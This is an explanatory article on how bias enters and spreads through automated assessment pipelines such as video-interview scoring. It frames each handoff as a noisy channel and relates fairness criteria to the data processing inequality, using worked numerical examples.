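# Machine-learning pipelines as chains of noisy channels: locating where bias enters and how it spreads

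## Background: assessment by machine, bias and noisy channels

In an automated video interview, a job applicant answers set questions alone in front of a camera, and software turns the recording into a score. Employers use the score to decide whom to meet in person. Similar systems infer emotion, depression or personality from voices, faces and text. Each of these systems is a pipeline, a sequence of steps that begins with a recording of someone's behaviour and ends with a decision about that person. Error can enter at any step, and some errors affect one group of people more than another. To find where such errors enter, *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) proposes treating each handoff in a pipeline as a noisy channel, a concept from the theory of communication. Affective computing is the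 branch of computer science that infers people's mental states from their behaviour.

### From a recording to a shortlist

Booth and colleagues examined their own pipeline, using 511 college students who applied for a fictitious job. Each student saw six questions, one at a time and in random order, including one about a recent difficult situation at work. For each question, students had a few minutes to prepare and then recorded an answer of one to three minutes.

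IBM speech-recognition software transcribes her speech, and other programs measure her voice and movements. The results are features, the measured inputs to a model, such as how often she used a given word or phrase, how loud her voice was and how much her body moved. Each person had roughly 7,900 features, with about 7,500 from words, 125 from the sound of the voice and 250 from the face and body. The researchers averaged them over the six answers, so each interview became a single row of numbers. Later stages use only this row, which includes the effects of any words the speech recogniser misheard.

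A trained model converts the row into a score for each of seven qualities: the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, openness, extraversion, emotional stability and conscientiousness), intelligence as others perceive it, and hireability. The last step is a rule for choosing people. Booth and colleagues ranked everyone on a score and shortlisted the top 10%, about 51 people.

The model's way of scoring comes from examples. In supervised learning, a computer receives inputs together with known outputs and searches for a formula that leads from the one to the other. Linear regression is the simplest case:

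score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

The x's are a person's features, and training means choosing the weights b so that the scores are as close as possible to the known outputs. Booth and colleagues instead used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

The known outputs are called ground truth, which is misleading. In this pipeline, the ground truth was the average rating from at least three trained people who had watched her answers. Tay, Woo and colleagues warn in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias* that such labels have all the limitations of ordinary data, and that a model trained on fallible labels gives fallible predictions.

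Testing the model does not solve this problem. Booth and colleagues divided the participants into five parts, trained the model on four and predicted scores for the fifth, taking each part in turn. Predicting for unseen people matters a lot when there are fifteen times as many features as participants, because a model with that many features can fit its training examples by coincidence. But the test compares the predictions with scores from the same panel of raters, so a model that reproduced all the raters' mistakes would get a perfect result.

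Some newer systems need far fewer scored examples. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) tested general-purpose language models on transcripts of spoken interviews, with few or no worked examples. Such a model still depends on the transcript, and its creators still need human ratings to check its scores.

### Bias and fairness

The raters were trying to judge a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as conscientiousness or job ability. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has dealt with constructs for decades. Its common reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations have published jointly since 1966, according to the *Testing Standards* web page of the National Council on Measurement in Education.

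Following this tradition, Booth and colleagues define bias as systematic error that affects the assessment of one group differently from another. A gap between two groups' average scores is not by itself bias, because it may reflect a real difference. For example, an accurate tape measure will show that men are taller than women on average.

Height also illustrates the relevant kind of error. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) compares two ways of measuring it. Someone using a ruler will hold it at a slight angle or misread a mark, but some readings are too high and others too low, so the average of many readings settles on the true height. On dating sites, both men and women overstate their height, and men do it more often and by a larger amount, so averaging more profiles does not remove the error. Suppose that men are 13 cm taller on average, and that men's profiles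 add 2 cm and women's add 1 cm (the figures are invented). The profiles then show a gap of 14 cm, of which 1 cm is bias.

Height can be checked with a ruler, but conscientiousness has no equivalent. If raters score women as more conscientious than men, the scores alone cannot settle whether the difference is real or comes from the raters' bias. It also matters who does the rating. In *AVI-Personality* (2026), a dataset of recorded interviews, the links between personality ratings and demographic variables differed between self-reports and observers' ratings. In the self-reports, all six personality traits varied with age.

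Psychometricians distinguish between two kinds of error, contamination and deficiency. Contamination is information that gets into an assessment but is irrelevant to the construct being measured. *Validity*, the first chapter of the 2014 *Standards*, gives the example of an employment test with harder vocabulary than the job requires. Such a test partly measures English, which puts applicants who are still learning it at a disadvantage. Deficiency is relevant information that an assessment leaves out, as when a test of anxiety covers bodily reactions but omits anxious thoughts.

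Either of these becomes bias only when it affects some groups more than others. If thoughts matter equally to everyone's anxiety, the anxiety test is just poor, but if, say, older people's anxiety shows mostly in their thoughts, the test is also biased. Similarly, under the guidelines of ETS, the American testing organisation, irrelevant content that affects all test takers about equally makes a test less valid, and if it affects women more than men, it also makes the test less fair.

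ETS writes "fair" where Booth and colleagues would write "unbiased", but fairness is broader than the absence of bias. It is a value judgement about how people are assessed and treated. A company that chose its accountants by height could measure height flawlessly and without bias, and most people would still object to the procedure.

Booth and colleagues also offer an opposite case, in which they see more bias leading to a fairer result. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown, in a hypothetical exercise with real data, that a college admissions algorithm with access to applicants' race could admit more Black students while the student body met or exceeded its target for average grades. Booth and colleagues call any such algorithm inherently biased because race is irrelevant to the construct. That seems to go beyond their own definition of bias, which concerns errors and not inputs. If knowledge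 of race makes the predictions more accurate, the group-dependent error may well shrink.

Much of computer science uses the two words interchangeably, as both Booth and colleagues and Tay and colleagues point out. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" across the young field, and the inconsistency persists. *AVI-Personality*, for example, presents its demographic associations as an analysis of fairness, though a link between age and a trait is only a group difference, and showing that anything is wrong with it would take further evidence. Jacobs and Wallach doubt that better formulas could end the arguments over fairness, because people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of it. In Jacobs and Wallach's view, disputes that look mathematical are often about values.

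### Noisy channels

Claude Shannon founded the mathematical study of communication in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A channel receives a message and delivers it, possibly altered. When noise affects each symbol independently, a table of the probability of each output for every input describes the channel completely. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* begins with a channel that has two symbols and a fixed chance of flipping one into the other. For example, the message could be whether an applicant is suitable for a job, and the channel could flip 10% of messages.

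| Message sent | Probability of receiving "suitable" | Probability of receiving "unsuitable" |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unsuitable | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row adds up to 1. The table doesn't include the cause of a flip, which might be a bad line, a misheard word or a tired rater. The same kind of table can therefore describe a telephone line, a disk drive and, as Booth and colleagues propose, a person who rates interviews.

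Shannon distinguished noise from distortion. Distortion always turns a given input into the same output, so the receiver can undo it as long as no two inputs share an output. For example, the receiver could correct for a microphone that lowered every voice by exactly the same amount. Noise alters messages at random, and the receiver does not know which ones it has altered.

A noisy channel can lose a larger share of information than its error rate suggests. Shannon considered a channel that carries 1,000 symbols a second, 0s and 1s in equal proportion, and gets one in a hundred wrong. The symbols sent each second hold 1,000 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The receiver gets only 919 of those bits, not 990, because it cannot tell which symbols are wrong. By the same formula, a channel that flips one symbol in ten delivers about 0.53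 bits per symbol, so it loses nearly half the information. Processing the output afterwards cannot recover what was lost, a result called the data processing inequality.

Repetition reduces errors if the sender can arrange it in advance. MacKay calculates that sending every symbol three times and having the receiver take a majority vote lowers the error rate from 10% to about 3%. Averaging three people's ratings works on the same principle, but only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Raters who share a stereotype tend to mark down the same applicants, so averaging their ratings does little to correct the error.

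In the table above the chance of a flip is the same whoever the applicant is. Noise of that sort lowers accuracy for everyone, which makes an assessment worse without making it biased. Bias comes in when one group needs a different table from another, and the tables can differ in the size of the noise or in its direction. Imagine sending 100 applicants, 50 of them suitable, through each of these channels:

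| Channel | Suitable people marked unsuitable | Unsuitable people marked suitable | Total errors | Total marked suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% flips both ways | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 20% flips both ways | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 20% flips, downward only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

If men pass through the channel with 10% flips and women through the one with 20% flips both ways, the women suffer twice as many errors, but 50 people from each group are still rated suitable, so the group averages are the same. If the women instead pass through the channel that flips only downward, overall accuracy is 90% for both sexes, but ten suitable women are rated unsuitable and no unsuitable women are rated suitable. Tay and colleagues therefore accept either different predictions for people with the same ground truth or different accuracy across groups as evidence of bias in a trained model.

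### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Computer scientists have proposed dozens of formal criteria for comparing how a score treats groups, and most are variants of three. Independence holds when scores are statistically unrelated to group membership, so that any common cut-off selects the same share of each group. Separation holds when scores are unrelated to group among suitable people and also among unsuitable people, so that error rates are the same for each group. Sufficiency holds when people with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to.

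The channel with 10% flips can satisfy one of these criteria while failing the other two. Suppose it assesses 100 people from group A, of whom 50 are suitable, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 are. It marks 50 people in group A as suitable, 45 of them correctly, and 26 in group B, 18 of them correctly. Separation holds because everyone faced the same 10% risk of error. Independence fails because the channel marks 50% of group A as suitable but only 26% of group B. Sufficiency fails because a mark of "suitable" is right 90% of the time in group A and 69% of the time in group B. When the share of suitable people differs between groups, a yes-or-no score that carries some information but makes mistakes in both directions can satisfy at most one of the three criteria.

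Separation is closest to the psychometric idea of bias because it compares people who are alike in the quality being assessed. Booth and colleagues list equal error rates among the measures of bias and equal selection rates among the measures of fairness. They note that the *Standards* reject equal selection rates as a definition of fairness because groups may really differ. But checking separation reliably requires an accurate record of who is suitable. Suppose the raters wrongly label one in five of group B's suitable applicants unsuitable and make no other mistakes, and a model reproduces their labels exactly. Measured against those labels, the model makes no errors in either group and passes, even though it labels four of group B's 20 suitable applicants unsuitable.

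## The pipeline as a chain of senders, channels and receivers

Booth and colleagues wanted a systematic way to list where errors such as the raters' mislabelling can enter a pipeline. They started with a diagram of one person telling another something, and used copies of it to represent the whole pipeline.

### Two people talking

In their example, a woman tells a friend how she feels about a recent event. Her feelings are the *source concept*. She draws on past experience to choose a way to describe them, the *action plan*, and speaks. Her voice travels through the air, the *communication channel*. The friend hears the words, forms an *internal representation* of them and works out what they mean. This interpretation is the friend's *estimated concept*, and the exchange succeeds to the extent that it matches what the woman meant to convey.

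A woman telling a friend a story may have a speech impediment, so that she never conveys part of the message. The friend may be elderly and unable to hear high frequencies, or may forget the start of the story before the end. Booth and colleagues count the impediment and the poor memory as individual differences of the sender and receiver, but they assign the hearing loss to the channel, although the ear is as much a part of the friend as the memory is. The borders between sender, channel and receiver are partly a matter of choice, but this does little harm as long as every possible error has a place in the diagram.

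It matters more whether the group in question is the speaker's or the listener's. Booth and colleagues call this exchange biased because it is less accurate for people with speech impediments, hearing loss or memory difficulties. But a job interview assesses only the speaker. A rater who is hard of hearing biases the assessment only if they miss more from some groups of applicants than from others, for example by missing more words when the accent is unfamiliar.

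Much of the diagram comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which divides a communication system into an information source, a transmitter that turns the message into a signal, a channel where noise acts on the signal, a receiver that usually reverses what the transmitter did, and a destination. The mathematician Warren Weaver (1949) applied the scheme to conversation, with the speaker's brain as the source, the vocal system as the transmitter and the listener's ear as the receiver. Shannon had set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telephone company only has to deliver the sounds. Meaning does matter in an interview, because even a perfect recording is of little use if the rater misunderstands the answer.

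David Berlo's sender-message-channel-receiver model of 1960 paid more attention to the people. Berlo described both sender and receiver by their communication skills, attitudes, knowledge and social and cultural background, and the model is often taken to imply that communication works better when the two are alike. Critics say it neglects noise. Booth and colleagues' diagram in effect combines Shannon's noise with Berlo's people, and the people are probably more useful for finding bias. If listeners best understand speakers from their own background, that gives a reason for errors to differ between groups, which noise on the line does not.

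Booth and colleagues also draw on Mehu and Scherer's *A psycho-ethological approach to social signal processing* (2012), which they credit with treating communication as an encoded exchange of information. Mehu and Scherer are wary of that idea. They think it suits words and conventional gestures, but they see no evidence that people use a code to translate inner states into facial movements or tones of voice. They write that for such behaviour, encoding and decoding are "at best" a metaphor. They distinguish signals, which exist because of their effect on others, from cues, which merely happen to be informative. For example, a windsock signals the wind's direction, while a bending tree is only a cue to it.

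Many of the features in a video interview resemble the tree more than the windsock. An applicant chooses her words, but she hardly chooses the small irregularities in her voice, which the software also measures. If she has a plan, it is to appear conscientious, not to transmit her true level of conscientiousness. The terms "source concept" and "action plan" therefore describe personality assessment poorly.

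This objection doesn't apply to the mathematical idea of a channel, which is a table of the probability of each output for each input. The table requires no intention and no code, so it could describe how people of a given conscientiousness tend to speak or how far branches bend in a given wind. But Shannon's receiver reverses a known operation, whereas a rater has to guess what a pause or a smile reveals about a person, and the guess may be right for one group and wrong for another. Mehu and Scherer also want software to consider the setting, such as how many people are present, before it interprets a behaviour.

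### From the participant to the stakeholders

Booth and colleagues' diagram of model development includes five kinds of agent: a participant, human observers, a machine observer, a learning model and stakeholders. The stakeholders decide what the system is for and whether it is good enough. Information from the participant reaches the model by two routes. The human observers turn her behaviour into ratings, and the machine observer, which is software, extracts features from it.

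Some errors can enter before she says anything, when researchers choose the participants, because they usually choose whoever is convenient. Booth and colleagues imagine a system trained only on White people to judge hireability from tone of voice and nonverbal behaviour. For everyone else, the system would be deficient, because it would lack the patterns that indicate hireability in their groups, and contaminated, because it would apply White people's patterns to them.

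The participant sends behaviour, and the task itself can alter it. An awkward question may make someone answer the next one less well. The students in the video-interview study saw their questions in random order, which spreads such effects over everyone and turns a possible bias into noise. Randomising doesn't help an applicant who has to answer in her second language. She may know how she handled a difficult colleague but convey only part of it, and this loss depends on which group she belongs to.

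The human observers receive sound and pictures through a channel that can itself be a source of bias. Booth and colleagues give the example of videoconferencing, where bandwidth varies with socioeconomic status. On a weak connection, words drop out and faces freeze, so an interviewer gets less information about poorer applicants. The observers also add their own errors, because people tend to project their expectations onto what they see, and they expect different things from men and women, or from people with different accents.

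The diagram's "scoring and fusion" step combines the observers' judgements, which in the video-interview study meant averaging them. The calculation is the same for every student, but each student's raters came from a larger panel, so different students could have different raters. If the harsher raters happened to rate more of the men, the men's averages would be too low even though no rater treated men and women differently. Assigning raters at random makes a large imbalance unlikely.

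The machine observer receives the same behaviour and sends features. Booth and colleagues give the examples of facial-expression recognition software that is less accurate for people with darker skin, and eye trackers that work less well for people who wear corrective lenses. A bad recording harms both routes. If a poor microphone makes an applicant sound hesitant, the raters may mark her down for hesitancy while the software counts extra pauses, and the ratings and features will then agree. This agreement is not evidence that the recording was good.

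The machine observer usually passes the features to the model as a computer file. Storage rarely corrupts files on modern hardware, and Booth and colleagues consider it even less likely that such errors would affect one group more than another, so a developer can reasonably rule out this channel as a source of bias. Videoconferencing also moves digital data, but the quality of a home internet connection depends on money, which is unequally distributed between groups, whereas disk failures don't depend on whose interview is stored. A developer therefore has to consider both how noisy a channel is and whether anything that makes it noisy is associated with group membership. Even the file step can introduce bias if someone adds a rule to it. For example, a script that skipped every recording in which the software found no face would discard more recordings of people with darker skin if the software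 missed their faces more often.

The learning model receives ratings and features during training and sends predictions afterwards. Booth and colleagues argue that a model cannot itself be a source of bias if it stops changing after training, but can be if it keeps learning in use.

Stakeholders receive the predictions as a summary evaluation, which can hide differences between groups. For example, a model that is right about 85 of 90 people in group A and 5 of 10 in group B is right 90% of the time overall. A stakeholder who sees only that figure will not learn that the model does no better than a coin toss for group B. Stakeholders cause this loss of information themselves, because they choose the measure of success.

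If the results disappoint the stakeholders, they change something and run the process again. Stakeholders are therefore at both ends of the pipeline, because they receive information last but also chose the participants, the questions and the software. Booth and colleagues give selecting a machine observer with unequal accuracy as an example of how such choices can introduce bias. Upstream sources of bias therefore include decisions that stakeholders made months before the first recording.

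The diagram covers only the development of a model. When the finished model is used, a new applicant's recording goes through the machine observer and the model, and no human observer rates her. The raters' mistakes can still affect her, but only through what the model learned from them.

Booth and colleagues' diagram ends with satisfied stakeholders. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) describes the pipeline as a series of mathematical functions that each turn one set of data into another, and follows it into deployment. The last function turns the model's prediction into a final decision. It is hard to change because it usually consists of institutions or human decision-makers. A recruiter who trusted low scores but second-guessed high ones would be part of that function, and testing the model alone would not reveal the habit.

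### Sources and manifestations

Booth and colleagues group the agents into four stages and list ways to compare groups at three of them.

| Stage | Main agent | What it produces | Examples of comparisons between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Human observers | Ratings, combined into labels | None listed |
| Feature | Machine observer | Features | Whether group membership is itself a feature |
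| Prediction | Learning model | Scores | Whether scores follow the ratings equally closely in each group |
| Decision | Stakeholders | Acceptances and rejections | Error rates and selection rates |

The ground-truth and feature stages run side by side. Booth and colleagues list nothing for the ground-truth stage because nobody can observe the construct, so developers must establish a ground truth before they can measure anything against it. Booth and colleagues leave checking the labels to older psychometric methods such as differential item functioning, which tests whether people who are equal on the construct but belong to different groups tend to get different results on the same item.

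They also distinguish the source of a bias from its manifestation. The source is the agent or channel where group-dependent error enters, and the manifestation is the observed group difference in error. The measurements in the table can detect only manifestations. If one does, the source lies at the point of measurement or upstream of it.

Booth and colleagues cite a case from Muralidhar and colleagues, who ran mock job interviews in person. Their automated assessment often rated men substantially higher than women on professional, social and communication skills. Muralidhar and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the people who had supplied the ground truth, whose reading of social cues might have reflected gender stereotypes. If they were right, a developer who examined only the model would have missed the source of the bias.

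To see how the search can work, suppose that a speech recogniser misses 5% of native speakers' words and 20% of second-language speakers' words, and that the model treats long answers as a sign of openness. Second-language speakers' word counts will be too low, which will lower their openness scores and leave them with too few places on the shortlist. All three errors have the same cause. Comparing the transcripts with the recordings will reveal the difference in missed words, and if the recordings are equally clear for both groups, the recogniser is the source.

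That search succeeds because a person can listen to the recording and hear what the applicant said. Developers can check a handoff this way only when they can see both what went in and what came out, as they can for the steps from recording to transcript, from individual ratings to their average, and from scores to a shortlist. They cannot see an applicant's conscientiousness, so they cannot check the step from it to her behaviour or the whole path from it to her rating, and many of the more worrying errors could enter there.

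The two routes cause a further difficulty. Suppose that a sample has as many women as men, the two groups are equally conscientious, the raters score women half a point too low, and the features contain no trace of anyone's sex. The model then cannot reproduce the raters' error, so on average it gives both sexes scores a quarter of a point below the men's average rating. Measured against the ratings, the model seems to favour women by half a point, even though it is the only part of the pipeline that treats the two groups alike.

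The rule about looking upstream still holds here, because the ratings are upstream of the comparison. But the comparison shows only that the two routes disagree, not which is wrong. Real features such as vocal pitch carry information about sex, so a real model would probably copy some of the raters' error, and the apparent bias would shrink.

Where bias enters matters because a change elsewhere in the pipeline may not help. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* gives the example of an unrepresentative sample. If the sampling is at fault, choosing different features or labels, or changing the goal the model optimises, may be misguided. Someone who improves the sample is also assuming that the features and labels are acceptable.

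### Construct, observed and decision spaces

Any judgement about the step from the construct to the data rests on an assumption, which *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) makes explicit. The paper describes decision-making as a passage through three spaces. The construct space contains people's actual characteristics that matter for the decision, the observed space contains measurements of them, and the decision space contains the outcomes. In college admissions, for example, grit is in the construct space, a score on a grit questionnaire is in the observed space, and admission or rejection is in the decision space.

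In each space, the distance between two people is small if they are alike. Friedler and colleagues judge a step by how much it distorts these distances. If two applicants have equal grit but their questionnaire scores differ by six points, the questionnaire has added six points of distance between them. Their measure of unequal treatment, *group skew*, is the distortion of distances between groups divided by the distortion within groups.

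Exaggerated heights on dating sites show how distortion can occur entirely between groups. If all men add the same amount to their height and all women add a smaller amount, height differences within each sex stay the same, but the gap between the sexes grows. The ratio of between-group to within-group distortion would then have a denominator of zero, so Friedler and colleagues shift every point slightly at random before calculating it.

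Friedler and colleagues call group skew *structural bias* when it arises between the construct space and the observed space, and *direct discrimination* when it arises between the observed space and the decision space. As in Booth and colleagues' pipeline, the task is to find where the skew enters, but here there are two places to look instead of many. Friedler and colleagues also separate random error from error that depends on group, and they regard random error as manageable with ordinary statistical methods.

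Nobody can calculate structural bias directly because the construct space can't be observed, so a designer has to make an assumption. Friedler and colleagues describe two. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements preserve the real distances between people almost exactly. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of the construct, so any sizeable gap between them in the data comes from the measurement or from circumstances that the decision should disregard.

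They then prove that different procedures suit different assumptions. If measurements reflect people accurately ("what you see is what you get"), a procedure that treats people with similar measurements similarly also treats people who really are similar similarly. This doesn't hold for yes-or-no decisions, because two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. If the groups are assumed to be equal, a procedure that gives them equal outcomes is non-discriminatory.

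The wrong combination can do damage. Suppose one group really is better at the task, but the measurements exaggerate its lead. A procedure that equalises outcomes will remove the real difference along with the exaggeration, and members of the better group will lose places to less able people.

Booth and colleagues come close to assuming "what you see is what you get" when they discuss labels. They recommend training the raters, using a diverse panel, monitoring agreement and removing poor raters, so that one can better trust that group differences in the ratings reflect true differences. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot prove the assumption, because a well-trained and diverse panel can still share a misconception. A developer who assumed instead that the groups were equal would read the same gap in the ratings as bias.

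### A guide without calculations

Friedler and colleagues considered measuring each step by mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, but decided this was unnecessary. They argue that a fair decision requires that people with similar grit end up with similar data, not that anyone can reconstruct an applicant's grit from the data.

Booth and colleagues borrow the noisy channel from communication theory, but they don't calculate channel capacity or mutual information, or give a table of probabilities for any handoff. The closest they come is a filter, unrelated to bias, that used a measure related to mutual information. It removed two-word and three-word phrases from the features unless the words occurred together much more often than expected by chance.

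Channel capacity would be impossible to calculate for most of the handoffs that matter. The calculation would require a separate table for each group, showing how often raters give each score to people at each true level of conscientiousness, and nobody knows the true levels. Capacity would be of limited interest even if someone could calculate it, because it is the most information a channel could carry if the sender used the best possible code, and applicants cannot redesign how their personalities show.

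Booth and colleagues use the channel to find sources of bias. At each sender, channel and receiver, a developer asks what irrelevant information could get in, what relevant information could get lost, and whether either is likely to affect one group more than others. These questions are useful because they lead the developer to check microphones, rater assignments and discarded files, which a test of the finished model would miss. But the answers identify only possible sources of bias, not how much error each one contributes.

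The diagram also does not guarantee that the list is complete. Booth and colleagues name seven problems as examples, including sampling bias, omitted variables and observer bias, and warn that any such list may leave things out. They add that these problems may cause bias in the psychometric sense but are not themselves bias. Tay and colleagues, who include five of the six people behind the 2021 diagram, concede that their later framework clarifies measurement bias but does not make it less complex.

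## What the mathematics of channels implies about bias

Some results from the mathematics of channels hold whatever the probabilities are, including a limit on how much bias a stage can add if it applies the same rule to everyone. However, the mathematics cannot supply the amounts missing from the diagram of senders and receivers.

### Stages as probability tables

Let C stand for the construct, A for the applicant's group, X for the features, S for the score and D for the decision. In the simplest case, C is either "qualified" or "unqualified" and A is either a or b. Each stage is then a table of conditional probabilities:

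- P(X | C, A) is the probability of each possible row of features for a person with construct C in group A.
- P(S | X) is the probability of each score given the features.
- P(D | S) is the probability of each decision given the score.

The first table covers everything from the applicant's behaviour to the software that measures it. It includes A because equally qualified people from different groups may answer differently, or the software may make more errors recognising one group's speech. If the table is the same for both groups, the features are free of bias in the psychometric sense. The other two tables leave A out, so they describe group-blind stages, which apply the same rule to everyone. Group membership can affect the output of these stages only through their input.

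A model whose input has no column for sex is group-blind in this sense, even if it can infer sex from vocal pitch. A recruiter who reads the score next to a name and a photograph is not group-blind, because the name and photograph reveal the applicant's group by another route. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) uses the same structure. In its hiring example, the data are a résumé, the hidden attribute is gender or ethnicity, and whoever processes the résumé has no direct access to that attribute.

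### The data processing inequality

The mutual information between group and score, I(A;S), is the average number of bits that the score reveals about the group:

I(A;S) = Σ P(A,S) × log₂ [ P(A,S) / (P(A) × P(S)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of group and score. The result is zero if both groups have the same distribution of scores. It is one bit if the groups are equally large and never share a score, because the score is then enough to determine which of the two groups a person belongs to.

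The data processing inequality explains why nobody can recover what a noisy line has lost, and it also limits what a score can reveal about group. If the score depends on group only through the features, then

I(A;S) ≤ I(A;X)

Anyone who has the features can run the model and obtain the score, so they can guess the group at least as well as someone who has only the score. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, shows that this kind of argument works without probabilities, as long as every rule available to someone with the processed data is also available to someone with the original data.

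The same holds among people who are equal on the construct, provided the model receives nothing but the features:

I(A;S | C) ≤ I(A;X | C)

In this version, which concerns bias, the right-hand side is zero if the features are unbiased, so no group-blind model can produce biased scores from them, even if prejudiced raters supplied its training labels. If the features carry information about group, they limit how biased the scores can be, and the labels affect how close the scores come to that limit. For example, vocal pitch can let a model copy the raters' error.

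The inequality can make a fairness requirement redundant. Zamani and colleagues require their processed data to satisfy separation, which they call equalised odds. But they also assume that group is related to the original data only through the quality of interest. Under that assumption the original data are already unbiased, so any group-blind processing satisfies separation.

Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, deal with the more realistic case in which the features carry information about group. They pass the features through an extra group-blind channel before prediction. They choose this channel so that its output reveals as much as possible about the label, but no more than a fixed amount about group among people with the same label. Their search for the best channel did not always converge when the fairness requirement was strict, and they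 suggest that some levels of fairness may be unattainable at a given accuracy. The failure to converge is weak evidence for this, since a better search might succeed.

In practice, the ceiling is often too high to be very useful. The thousands of features in Booth and colleagues' pipeline included many measurements of the voice, which very likely revealed nearly every speaker's sex. I(A;X | C) would then be close to one bit, which allows almost any amount of bias between men and women in the scores.

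Mutual information also depends on group sizes. Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, warn that mutual information is close to zero when one group is very small, whatever the model does. Suppose group b makes up 1% of applicants, and a model passes everyone in group a and nobody in group b. Each person's result reveals their group with certainty, but the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because there was little uncertainty about group before the decision.

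Total variation distance avoids this problem. It is the largest difference between two groups' probabilities of falling into the same set of outcomes, which is 100 percentage points in this example. Like mutual information, it cannot grow at a group-blind stage. *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (Farokhi, 2021) proves that the probability of any output can differ between groups by at most twice the distance between their input distributions. The bound holds even without the factor of two.

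Farokhi uses the result to repair data before any model uses them. In American census records from 1994, men tended to work longer hours than women. Farokhi altered the records until both sexes had the same joint distribution of working hours and education. Any model that used only these two features would then produce the same distribution of predictions for both sexes. The repair can make predictions less accurate, and it requires knowing each person's sex.

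Both measures compare whole distributions, whereas a developer usually checks one feature at a time. Ten features may each differ slightly between men and women, and a model that adds them up may produce scores that differ much more, so a standardised mean difference can grow at a group-blind stage. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the ten features together already distinguished men from women. But a developer who had only checked each feature separately would probably blame the model.

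A model may also fail to use information that is present. Khodadadian and colleagues point out that transforming the features can make a classifier more accurate without adding information, because most learning algorithms can produce only certain kinds of formula. Information about group membership can likewise go unused until someone replaces the model with a more flexible one, and bias then appears in the scores although nothing upstream has changed.

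The inequality also does not determine who benefits. If a speech recogniser misses more words from second-language speakers, the same error will lower their scores under a model that rewards long answers and raise them under one that rewards brevity.

### Why sufficiency can be lost

The inequality covers two of the three formal criteria, independence and separation. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, measure departures from independence by I(A;S) and departures from separation by I(A;S | Y), where A is the group, S is the score and Y is the label. Neither quantity can grow at a group-blind stage. The paper measures departures from sufficiency by I(A;Y | S), the information that group still provides about the label once the score is known, and this quantity can grow at such a stage.

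Suppose a test gives low, middle and high scores to 100 people in each group, and each score means the same in both groups:

| Score | Share who are suitable | People in group a | People in group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Middle | 50% | 30 | 50 |
| High | 90% | 50 | 30 |

Sufficiency holds, because anyone who knows the score learns nothing more about suitability from the group. Independence fails, because group a has 20 more people with high scores. If the company merges the middle and high scores into a single "pass", 80 people pass in each group, so independence holds. But sufficiency now fails, because 60 of the 80 who pass in group a are suitable (75%), compared with 52 of the 80 in group b (65%).

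An identity connects the three gaps:

I(A;Y | S) = I(A;Y) + I(A;S | Y) − I(A;S)

The first term on the right depends only on the applicants and their labels, so if a stage reduces the independence gap by more than it reduces the separation gap, the sufficiency gap must rise. Hamman and Dutta give an extreme case, in which the label matches group membership 90% of the time and the prediction is unrelated to group. The prediction satisfies independence and separation, but its sufficiency gap is 0.53 bits, which is all the information group membership provides about the label. Tossing a coin for each applicant would have the same result. Because a stage can increase the sufficiency gap just by discarding information, an increase is not evidence that the stage treated the groups differently.

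The separation and sufficiency measures use the label, not the construct. So if the raters are biased, unbiased features can have a separation gap against the labels even though they have none against the construct.

### A three-stage example

In an example pipeline, every stage gives a yes-or-no result. Groups a and b each have 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified. The first stage recognises 95% of the qualified people in group a and 80% of those in group b. A shared model then flips 10% of the results in each group. A human reviewer then rejects 10% of group b's positive results and none of group a's. The table shows the results at each stage for the 500 qualified people in each group. Its last column gives the mutual information between group and result among them.

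| After | Group a accepted | Group b accepted | Gap | Information about group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 475 (95%) | 400 (80%) | 15 points | 0.039 bits |
| Shared model | 430 (86%) | 370 (74%) | 12 points | 0.016 bits |
| Reviewer | 430 (86%) | 333 (66.6%) | 19.4 points | 0.038 bits |

In group b, the shared model turns 40 of the 400 correct acceptances into rejections and 10 of the 100 mistaken rejections into acceptances, leaving 370 correct acceptances. In general, suppose a group-blind stage accepts a share t of the positives it receives and a share f of the negatives. An acceptance rate of p then becomes f + (t − f)p. Because t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between their acceptance rates is multiplied by t − f, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 here. The gap cannot grow, because t − f cannot exceed 1.

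The gap grows from 12 points to 19.4 when the reviewer acts. This would have been impossible if the reviewer had received only the model's results, so the reviewer must have had some other clue to group membership, such as a name. A falling gap would prove much less, because either ordinary noise or a reviewer who favoured group b could have reduced it, and nobody could tell which from these figures.

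Whether the pipeline as a whole made the bias worse depends on the measure. The final gap is larger than the gap after the first stage in percentage points, but slightly smaller in bits. The measures disagree because a given difference in rates carries more information about group membership when the rates are close to 0% or 100%.

One way to find out how much each stage contributed to the final 19.4-point gap is to repair that stage and see how the gap changes. Here, repairing the first stage means raising its recognition rate in group b to 95%, repairing the model means removing its flips, and repairing the reviewer's stage means stopping the extra rejections.

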